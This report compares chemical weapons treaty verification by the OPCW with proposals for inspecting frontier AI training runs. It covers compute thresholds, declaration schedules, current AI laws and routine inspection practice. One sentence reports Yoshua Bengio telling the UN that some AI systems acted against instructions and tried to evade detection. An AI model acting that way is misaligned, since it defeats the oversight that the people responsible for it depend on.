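# Lessons from chemical weapons verification for inspecting frontier AI training

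## How the chemical weapons treaty checks compliance, and what AI inspectors would be asked to check

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and provides for international inspectors to check that members comply. Governments signed the treaty in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries it out. Nearly every state had joined by 2025, for a total of 193 members. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither.

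Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Some researchers, and the heads of some of the companies that build these models, want governments to agree to limit their development, or at least to notify each other of it. To check compliance, inspectors would have to look inside commercial sites where most of the work is legitimate and the owners have secrets to protect. The Convention's negotiators faced the same problem. The OPCW has dealt with it for almost thirty years, and some of that experience is discouraging.

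### What the Convention bans, and who does what

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp 2019) explains that states' reservations largely reduced the Protocol to a promise not to use the weapons first. Trapp is a chemist who advised the Convention's negotiators and then spent 13 years on the OPCW's staff. The Convention prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons as well as using them. It also requires members to destroy existing stocks and eliminate the plants that made them, by set dates and under inspection. Under its general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder keeps it for a permitted purpose, so the treaty reaches well into ordinary industry.

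Four bodies share the work of checking compliance. In each member state, a national authority, often an office within a ministry, collects reports from companies that handle relevant chemicals, forwards them to the OPCW in The Hague, and receives inspectors. The Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's staff under a Director-General, establishes the facts, and the Executive Council of 41 member states judges them. The Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, has final responsibility and may impose measures on a state that does not comply.

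If inspectors find a chemical at a plant and the owner cannot account for it, the Secretariat only reports what they found and how it bears on the state's obligations. The Council then consults the state and can ask it to fix the problem within a set time. If the state does not, the Council can recommend that the Conference act. The Conference may suspend some of the state's rights and privileges under the treaty or, where the damage is serious, recommend that members take collective measures against it. Either body can take a grave case to the United Nations, where only the Security Council can authorise force.

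The voting rules differ because the negotiators expected the Council to need quick decisions. The Conference seeks consensus on matters of substance and, only if that fails, pauses and then votes. The Council decides by a two-thirds vote of its full membership, or 28 of 41 members.

The treaty is vague about who finally determines that a state has broken the rules, and the drafters of an AI agreement would do well to settle this. Some negotiators held that each member must judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power. In his account, the whole arrangement worked well until sarin and chlorine were used in the Syrian war, when geopolitical interests split the members. The OPCW had a separate staff to find facts, but this did not prevent the split because the verdict still lay with governments that had allies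 to protect.

To keep them independent, inspectors are barred from taking instructions from any government and have legal immunities while they work. The OPCW also recruits them from as many regions as it can. Their methods must be scientifically validated and robust enough to use in the field. Chemical analysis could meet that requirement from the start, but most proposed tools for inspecting AI do not yet meet it.

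### Four ways of establishing the facts

A clarification request is a formal question from one member to another about a doubtful matter, sent directly or through the Executive Council, which may call in experts. A routine inspection is a planned visit to a site that a member has declared, to check that the declaration is true; it implies no accusation. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any site in a member's territory, declared or not, at another member's request. The Council can stop it only by a vote of three quarters of its members (31 of 41). In an investigation of alleged use, a team takes samples and interviews victims and witnesses to establish whether someone has used chemical weapons.

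Questions, planned visits and short-notice visits all have obvious equivalents for AI. An investigation of alleged use has no obvious equivalent, at least under a rule about training, because a state would break such a rule by doing the computation, whether or not anyone used the resulting model. The nearest equivalent might be an inquiry into a model that appears with abilities no declared training run can explain.

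### What a frontier training run is

A frontier AI model consists of a very large number of numerical values, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. In the main phase, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats this over trillions of words. In later phases, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, and the software adjusts the weights according to the results.

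No single chip could finish this work in a useful time, so the developer divides it among thousands of specialised chips, or many tens of thousands in the largest runs. Because the chips have to exchange results continually as they compute, they sit together on very fast networks, usually in one data centre or a few. Chips linked in this way form a training cluster, and a run on one takes weeks or months. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), by the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes such a cluster as a physical industrial installation with its own power, cooling and networking needs. It also points out that the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A chemical plant that can make both pesticides and weapons poses a similar problem.

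Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). This is roughly the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the duration in seconds. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, the compute required for frontier training had by then doubled about every six months for a decade, which is a sixteenfold increase every two years.

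This arithmetic is the main reason proposals for inspecting AI concentrate on compute. Buying chips, housing them and supplying them with electricity all leave evidence. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a reasonably accurate figure for the energy reaching a data centre would give a reasonable estimate of the computation done there, though they caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Looking inside the finished model is much less promising. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for reliably proving anything to another party.

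Training produces a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model on a small fraction of the chips that trained it. Inspectors could count the shells in a chemical stockpile and watch workers destroy them, but nobody can show that no copy of a file remains. The timing of inspection therefore matters more for AI than for chemicals. Daley observes that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

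Few organisations can carry out a frontier training run in late 2026. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest models. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train on a very large scale, and the leading Chinese developers are some months behind. Chip supply is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. American export controls restrict which chips China can buy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip available to Chinese buyers under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week, the US government tightened its controls on foreign data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. Renting complicates inspection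 because the company that trains a model and the cluster it uses may be in different countries.

### The reference rule

To judge whether chemical inspection would work for AI, we need a specific obligation for inspectors to check. No such treaty exists, but Daley proposes one between the United States and China as a thought experiment. This report uses a simple version of it, called the reference rule, which requires states to declare in advance every training run above a compute threshold and forbids undeclared runs above that threshold.

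The reference rule is milder than the Convention, which bans its members from having chemical weapons at all. Under the rule, a state could train models of any size if it declared them and allowed monitoring, so it would keep its programme but give its rivals warning. Much of Daley's version resembles the OPCW's system. Laboratories and data-centre operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare these with inventories of chips. If the evidence pointed to a breach, the secretariat could ask for managed access, which lets the host protect its secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a related scheme in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and the companies that rent out computing power confirm the notice before granting access. The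 Board thinks this is technically feasible but does not address the politics.

Politics may well determine whether inspections work. Daley assumes that both states want warning more than surprise, and says explicitly that he does not establish this. A state that expected a lasting advantage from being first would lose by giving notice, however good the inspectors were. By contrast, most of the Convention's members had already decided they could do without chemical weapons.

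If states did adopt the rule, each would want to know whether the others' declared runs match their declarations, which requires access to known sites, and whether the others have undeclared runs or data centres. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods for detecting violations and group them by the consent they need. States can use satellites, customs records, financial intelligence, energy data and whistleblowers without the suspected state's agreement. Visits to data centres, chip factories and AI developers require its permission. Chips that report their location or use depend on prior agreements about hardware. Inspectors would need the methods that require no consent to learn where hidden sites might be. A determined state could counter those methods by putting a data centre underground, pumping the waste heat into a lake, or spreading the computation over several smaller sites.

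### Where international talks stand

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not yet discussed inspectors in public. In early September 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the two countries were preparing for their first official talks devoted solely to AI since Donald Trump returned to office. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and on a further dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). That dialogue was to cover sharing testing methods and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

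When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific governments there that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled its development (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). According to Bessent in AsiaOne, Trump and Xi did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This commitment does not limit training, and Bessent mentioned no way to check it. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

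The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, but even discussion is contentious there. On 25 November 2026, a committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in convening talks on non-military AI, and both the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

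Inspection has nonetheless become a practical subject, partly because the heads of several leading AI companies now support slower development (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). A government that slowed its own companies would want proof that its rivals were doing the same. At a Security Council meeting in September, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that some systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed evaluation and verification systems for states to use (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*).

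### The tasks of an inspection regime

To enforce the reference rule, negotiators would first have to decide what states must declare, and define it in terms that still work as the technology changes. They would then need routine access to the declared sites on terms the companies could accept, and a way for inspectors at a training cluster to confirm a declaration without taking the developer's secrets. They would also need a procedure for entering undeclared sites at short notice, and some reason to expect that governments would use it. They would have to provide for dangerous activities that their lists and thresholds missed. The hardest task would be planning for a state that files a false declaration and then controls the inspectors' visas, routes and safety.

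## Deciding what must be declared: chemical schedules and compute thresholds

Negotiators who regulate an industry need a ban broad enough to cover whatever a cheat might invent, and a reporting duty precise enough for a factory manager to follow. The Convention's drafters handled the two separately. They defined the ban by purpose, then drew up lists of chemicals to determine which plants report to the OPCW and receive its inspectors. Anyone drafting rules for AI training would also have to choose whether to separate the two.

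### A ban defined by purpose

The general purpose criterion in Article II of the Convention defines every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making one) as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity. Munitions and equipment designed to release toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons in their own right.

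Chlorine, for example, appears on none of the Convention's schedules, and waterworks use it in bulk. Chlorine in a bomb is still a chemical weapon because of its intended use. The Convention's wording on types and quantities gives governments something more tangible than intention to argue about. A defence laboratory can justify holding a few grams of nerve agent to test detectors and protective clothing, but not several tonnes.

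A definition like this covers chemicals that nobody has made yet, but it is little help in planning inspections. Companies cannot report every substance that might poison someone, and a staff of about a hundred inspectors cannot visit every site that holds one.

### Inspection defined by lists

The drafters therefore added three schedules in an annex to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The schedules identify chemicals for verification and, according to the annex, "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A chemical missing from them can still be a weapon, as the Novichok nerve agents were before an amendment added them in 2020. Some entries name a single chemical, and others describe a family by its molecular structure so that a chemist cannot evade the list by slightly changing a known agent.

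UK government (2016) guidance on OPCW inspections describes the schedules as a rough ranking of chemicals by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. According to the guidance, plants making unscheduled organic chemicals are also covered because their equipment is so versatile. The table gives the main grounds for listing and the yearly quantities that trigger each duty.

| Category | Main grounds for listing | Example | Declaration | Inspection |
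|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past use as a weapon, or high risk of such use; little or no permitted use | Sarin | Every approved production facility, except laboratories making under 100 g | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Significant risk as a weapon or as an important precursor; not made in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
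| Schedule 3 | Past use as a weapon, or risk as a toxic chemical or precursor; may be made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | None; the plant's versatility is the reason for including it | Acetone | Above 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes in either case |

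A state may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. With small exceptions, it must make them at a single facility whose reaction vessels hold no more than 100 litres each. The drafters limited the equipment as well as the product so that a state could not quickly turn a permitted laboratory into a factory.

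Several details of this system would carry over to AI with little change. For Schedule 2, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold, so the Secretariat learns about plants that are still too small to be worth inspecting. Plants that make, process or consume Schedule 2 chemicals must all report, and each state reports its imports and exports by country, so the Secretariat can compare one party's figures with another's. An AI rule could likewise require declarations from both the developer and the data centre it rents.

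Schedule 3 producers report output in broad bands, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, which reveals less to a competitor than an exact figure would. A developer could report training compute in the same way.

The Convention also sets a precedent for advance notice. States declare planned production of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins, and any activity they add later at least five days before it starts. Five days is short, but the same rule for AI would put a declaration on file before a training run lasting weeks had got very far.

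Inspections become lighter further down the ranking. According to the OPCW's 2014 fact sheet *Three Types of Inspections*, a Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice of a visit that may last 96 hours, while a Schedule 3 plant gets at least 120 hours' notice of a visit that may last 24 hours.

### Compute thresholds in current law

No treaty has an equivalent list for AI, but legislators have begun using training compute to decide which developers must disclose information to the public. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶.

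| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the European Commission; testing of the model, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protection | The state attorney general can sue |
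| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Registration, a published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | The state can seek fines, up to $1 million for a first violation |

Developers calculate their own compute figures, and none of the three sends inspectors to a training cluster to check them. The European Commission has the strongest powers, since it can examine a model through an interface or ask for its source code, but it would learn more from this about what the model can do than about how many operations went into it. The American laws rely on publication, penalties and employees' willingness to speak up.

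These laws also bind companies, whereas a treaty would have to bind governments. The EU Act exempts AI built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a rival government would learn nothing from European filings about the projects it would care about most. The laws do give treaty negotiators some tested definitions and a group of companies that already track their compute.

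The EU Act comes closest to the Convention's two layers, because it uses a compute threshold for routine cases and a broader legal standard for cases the threshold gets wrong. Its legal category is a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", and exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs there. The developer may contest that presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold after considering factors such as test results and the number of business users.

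The Act is weaker on timing. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large runs and reserve chips well in advance, they will often have to give notice before training ends. But unlike the reference rule, the Act does not require notice before training starts.

Negotiators would also have to agree on which compute counts toward the total. SB 53 counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (the phase in which a model practises tasks) and other material changes. The EU's count can also include compute used to generate artificial training data. A treaty that counted only the first phase of training would give developers a reason to move work into later phases.

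### How long a cluster needs to reach the threshold

A training run on 100,000 chips would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

That rate is roughly 40 per cent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, because chips in a real cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. The H200 that Chinese buyers can get has the same rated speed, but newer chips are much faster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases its cost estimates on Nvidia's B200 working at half its rated speed on 8-bit numbers, a less precise format that chips process faster. The last column of the table uses the resulting rate of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

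| Chips | H100 class, to 10²⁵ FLOP | H100 class, to 10²⁶ FLOP | B200 with 8-bit numbers, to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 51 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 5 days |

A thousand of the older chips would take eight years to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and nobody would wait that long for a model, so the threshold in effect covers only very large clusters. A thousand of the newer chips would take less than a year and a half, which a patient government could accept. A treaty that listed data centres by their number of chips would therefore be out of date within one generation of hardware.

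The Convention has a better measure, production capacity, which it defines as the amount a plant could make in a year, based on its rated output or, failing that, its design. The equivalent for a cluster would be the number of operations it could perform in a year. A cluster could not reach 10²⁶ FLOP within twelve months if it stayed below about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second, which is the output of about 7,900 H100-class chips, or 1,400 B200s on the faster assumption. A tenfold safety margin, like the one for Schedule 2, would lower the declaration threshold to about 790 H100-class chips or 140 B200s.

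If the threshold were 140 chips, university computing centres and many firms with no interest in frontier models would have to be declared. Inspectors could still work with a long list. The OPCW had more than 5,000 declared industrial sites by 2014 and had inspected over 2,000 of them. But a long list would make it harder to persuade legislatures to approve a treaty.

Developers can also stay under a threshold by splitting a training run between sites. Chemical thresholds mostly apply to a plant site over a calendar year, so the output of two small sites is not added together. A training run split between two data centres still produces one model, so an AI treaty would have to count compute by model as well as by site. Daley calls a run spread over several firms or countries a problem of accounting and attribution, distinct from finding a hidden cluster. Each site's records might be accurate,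 and the breach would appear only when their compute was added together.

Faster and cheaper chips also bring more ordinary developers over a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But better training methods achieve the same ability with less computation, so the threshold may need to be lowered to catch worrying models. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from a research project at Uppsala University, points out that the Convention's 1997 inspection protocols still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The EU has allowed for this by letting the Commission adjust its threshold without a new law. A treaty would need something similar, but governments may be reluctant to let an international body change their obligations every year.

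### Does a training cluster have a chemical equivalent?

A deeper difficulty, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, is that sarin has no civilian use, while a single cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, rather than check whether a substance is present, as chemical inspectors do. Many older inspection procedures never required that kind of judgement.

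The comparison is a little unfair to the chemical regime, because sarin is its easiest case. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War but is now a raw material for plastics, so the Convention permits its manufacture and the OPCW tracks the quantities. A training cluster most resembles the plants in the last row of the schedules table, whose equipment could make many different chemicals. The OPCW monitors those plants because of what they could make, regardless of what they are making now.

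Even so, inspectors at a versatile chemical plant have something definite to look for. Inspections of Schedule 3 plants aim in particular to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, and above all that nobody is producing one. Finding an undeclared nerve agent in a pesticide factory would largely prove bad intent. AI has no agreed list of models whose mere existence would do the same. The reference rule avoids this problem by making the undeclared run itself the offence. Inspectors would look for computation that no declaration explains, and would not have to decide what it was for.

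The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a more general way of comparing technologies in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. They consider how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military form from its civilian form, and how deeply the technology is built into both sectors. Inspectors need to see more when the two forms look alike, and what they see reveals more sensitive information when the technology is used everywhere. Ships and aircraft are widely used, but their military and civilian forms are easy to tell apart. Nuclear plants can serve either purpose, but they form a small, separate sector, so a visit to one reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

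AI does badly on both counts, and Vaynman and Volpe place it in the "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that verifying the underlying models would probably require states to disclose algorithms, training data and plans for use, which no state would accept. They dismiss proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, as fundamentally flawed.

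Chemistry is somewhere in between. Armies that had chemical weapons kept them with specialised units, while the chemical industry supplies almost every part of the economy. An inspector in a chemical plant might learn a trade secret but was unlikely to learn much about a country's air force. In an AI data centre, commercial and military secrets could be on the same machines.

The argument is less damaging to the reference rule than to other kinds of AI treaty. If every run above the threshold must be declared, inspectors do not need to tell military runs from civilian ones. But they would still have to enter buildings that contain secrets, and nobody has yet settled the technical question of whether they can check the amount of computation without learning what it was for.

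Vaynman and Volpe also claim that AI lacks the choke points found in technologies that need specialised manufacturing, which is hard to reconcile with TSMC's dominance of advanced chip-making. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American export controls. DeepSeek's success shows that chips can get past sales controls, but not that they are untraceable. Daley, who uses the same framework, is more hopeful. He thinks large-scale computing sits uneasily between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where one fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent.

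Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that keeps military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate hardware and isolated networks. They cite long-range rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed military missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, missiles stood in hardened underground silos while space rockets still flew from open pads, so an observer could easily tell them apart. Governments had made this change for other reasons, but arms control later benefited from it.

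A declaration system could place lighter requirements on clusters with civilian markings. Such markings could add to a compute threshold but could hardly replace it. Unlike a missile silo, which is expensive and has no other use, a civilian cluster could train a military model overnight without looking any different afterwards.

### Tiers by compute, capability or use

Scher and colleagues have drafted the most explicit tiered list. Their agreement is much stricter than the reference rule because they want to stop development well short of superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task), which they expect would probably lead to human extinction. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. They would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about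 $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

Training times help explain the 16-chip limit. At the rate used above, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one, while a cluster of 100,000 would pass the upper one in seven hours. The proposal's weakness is that even the upper threshold is below the compute used to train some existing models. By Scher and colleagues' own figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone can download either. They defend a low threshold because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and setting it too high could be catastrophic. They also concede that better algorithms would keep improving models below any threshold, so they would restrict some AI research as well, a restriction with no counterpart for chemists in the Convention's schedules.

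A treaty could also list capabilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended networks, which are closer to what people fear than quantities of compute. Such a list would work better as a second trigger than as a replacement for the compute threshold, because a declaration has to come before training, and a developer learns what a model can do by testing it during training or afterwards. Test results also depend on the testers' skill and effort, and the state being inspected would have every reason to choose testers who make little effort. Under the second trigger, a state that found a listed capability in a model trained below the compute threshold would have to report it then, much as the European Commission can designate a model after the fact.

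Use is the least reliable basis for a tier. Companies handling Schedule 2 chemicals must state what the chemicals are for, and inspectors can follow the material into a product. AI moves between uses far more quickly. Vaynman and Volpe expect that militaries will convert civilian systems to military use in hours, a process that once took months. Developers could still state the intended use in a declaration, since a false statement might later count against them, but intended use should not determine whether they have to declare.

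Compute remains the main criterion largely because it can be estimated before training starts. Daley defends it similarly, as a workable warning sign for the near future rather than a measure of capability. He notes that developers can already add abilities to a finished model without a new training run by giving it more computation each time it answers. A list based on training compute would miss these gains, so it would need an expiry date or regular review.

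### Could anyone judge a purpose-based ban on AI?

A treaty might copy the general purpose criterion and forbid states from training models for prohibited ends, such as designing biological weapons. Like the chemical ban, it would cover methods that nobody has thought of yet, but proving a breach would be much harder.

The type and quantity of a chemical provide most of the evidence of whether it is intended for weapons. No amount of computation is suspicious in the same way, because the world's largest training runs are commercial. The type of model is not much better as evidence, since a model trained on virology papers may be intended for developing vaccines. Inspectors might find instructions, specialised training data or internal tests that suggest a weapons project, but a government could describe nearly all of these as defensive research.

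The Convention allows defensive work too, and keeps it small with the one-tonne cap and the limits on reaction vessels. A cap on size would not restrain AI similarly, because a military laboratory could adapt a general model that someone else had trained for weapons work, using a small number of chips, far below any threshold a treaty could enforce.

Purpose-based bans on AI do exist in domestic law. The EU AI Act, for example, outright prohibits some forms of social scoring, in which an authority or company ranks people by their behaviour and treats them worse as a result. Enforcement can draw on complaints from the people affected and on regulators' power to make a company explain itself in court. Neither is available against a great power's secret weapons project, because nobody is in a position to complain and no court can compel the state to hand over its files.

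The judgement would therefore fall to other governments, and the Convention's members were divided over Syria even when they had laboratory results. Records and instruments can help settle a dispute about whether a run used 9 × 10²⁵ or 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Daley warns that politicians who oppose an agreement will exploit any remaining doubt about such numbers. A dispute about motive would give them far more doubt to exploit.

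Negotiators could still borrow the Convention's two layers in a narrower form. The compute threshold would determine who must declare, and a general clause would forbid states to evade it, for example by splitting a run among several companies or leaving part of the training out of the count. Inspectors could look for evidence of evasion in chip inventories, contracts and data transfers without judging what the model was for. The clause would not cover a state that openly built something dangerous below the threshold, using a method the drafters had not foreseen. For that case, the parties would need the capability trigger and a quick way to revise the list.

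## Routine inspection of chemical plants and why industry accepted it

After the OPCW receives a company's figures, it can send a team to the plant to check them. It made 200 of these visits in 2024, mostly to private factories that nobody suspected of a violation. Thakur and Haru (2006), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, consider that no treaty before or since has reached so far into private business. American chemical companies nevertheless campaigned for the convention, and their reasons are relevant to anyone planning to inspect AI training.

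### One inspection, from declaration to closure letter

National law sets the duties of a company that makes, for example, thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes that is one chemical step away from mustard gas. In Britain, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals must give the government the data it asks for and admit OPCW inspectors to verify it. The British national authority deals with about 350 organisations a year.

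Each country's yearly declarations cover its plants' past and planned activities, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Only 76 of the 102 states that declared past activities in 2024 met the deadline, according to the OPCW's yearly report (2025).

The Secretariat then chooses its sites. A plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals, such as our thiodiglycol maker, receives an initial inspection and usually a facility agreement, a standing document that sets out what inspectors may see on later visits. The Secretariat then decides how often to return based on the risk. It picks Schedule 3 plants and plants making unscheduled chemicals largely at random, adjusting for geographical balance and any information it holds. No site in these three groups can receive more than two inspections a year. The Secretariat keeps its long-term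 schedule confidential, so a company learns of a visit only when the formal notice arrives.

| Category | Minimum notice | Maximum length | Inspections in 2024 | Share of inspectable sites visited | Average inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | Set by the Secretariat | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 | 3% | 10 |
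| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours | 137 | 3% | 8 |

The 96-hour and 24-hour limits can be extended. An inspector-day is one inspector's work for one day, so a typical visit to a plant making unscheduled chemicals might take three people a little under three days.

According to the OPCW's fact sheet on inspections, the team leader then divides up the work, and the inspectors read the plant's earlier declarations and reports, test and pack their equipment, and check their visas. They fly to an airport the host state has named in advance. Officials there compare the equipment with an approved list and must then get the team to the plant within 12 hours. A state may object to individual inspectors only before it receives notice that they are coming.

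At the site, managers have up to three hours to brief the inspectors on what the site makes, its safety rules, its confidentiality concerns and any changes since the last declaration. The inspection formally starts when the briefing ends. Inspectors may go anywhere in the plant that makes or uses the declared chemical. Elsewhere on the site, their access depends on the facility agreement or, without one, on rules that let the host protect secrets.

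Inspectors tour the equipment, interview staff and ask for photographs. At a Schedule 2 site, they also check quantities in the company's records. For thiodiglycol, purchases of raw material should roughly match what the company made, sold and still has in its tanks. Visits to sites in the lower categories are more qualitative, and inspectors there see records only if the host state agrees.

Inspectors can also ask for samples to analyse, but seldom do. Six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 involved sampling and analysis. The annual number never exceeded 11 in the decade to 2024, and it was zero in 2021 and 2022. At nearly all plants, the OPCW relies on observation, records and interviews.

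The team discusses its preliminary findings with the managers and the national authority within 24 hours of finishing. It drafts a final report within ten days, the host state adds its comments, and the Director-General receives both within 30 days of the inspection. If nothing needs clearing up, the Director-General sends a closure letter.

Most of what inspectors find is faulty paperwork. In 2024 they recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for unresolved doubts. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the team recommended that the state include more information in its declarations. Errors in declarations sent three teams to plants that did not qualify for inspection. One would expect these results from an honest industry, but also if a cheating state kept its weapons work away from declared plants, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone is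 cheating.

### How much of the industry the inspectors reach

At the end of 2024, 80 states had a total of 5,072 sites open to routine inspection. At 200 visits a year, inspectors would visit the average site about once every 25 years, but the interval varies widely by type of site. At the 2024 rate, they would visit a Schedule 2 site about every five and a half years and a plant making unscheduled chemicals about every 32 years.

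The negotiators also protected each country's industry as a whole by capping the number of its Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants that the Secretariat may inspect each year. The cap is three plus 5 per cent of the total number of these plants, or 20 if that is lower.

| Such sites in the state | Three plus 5% | Inspections allowed per year | Largest share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
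| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 400 | 23 | 20 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 2% |

A state with 400 such plants would qualify for 23 inspections a year under the formula, but the ceiling limits it to 20, so each plant would be inspected at most once every 20 years on average. Above 340 plants, each additional plant reduces the chance that any other will be inspected, so the ceiling most benefits countries with the largest chemical industries. In China, which has the largest, the OPCW carried out its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. That is an average of fewer than 20 a year since 1997, even including Schedule 1 and 2 inspections.

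The worldwide total is low because of the budget, which the member states set, rather than the ceiling. The formula would permit between 250 and 490 inspections a year across 80 states and about 5,000 declared plants in these two categories, depending on how the plants are distributed, but the OPCW made 147. Member states paid for 241 industry inspections of all kinds every year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and recovered to 160, 196 and then 200. Members have agreed to pay for 241 again in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*.

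Industry inspections also require modest staffing. They took 2,223 inspector-days in 2024, which would be about 22 days per inspector if the OPCW still had the roughly 100 inspectors it reported for 2014. Inspectors spend much of their remaining field time on Syria, Ukraine and old munitions.

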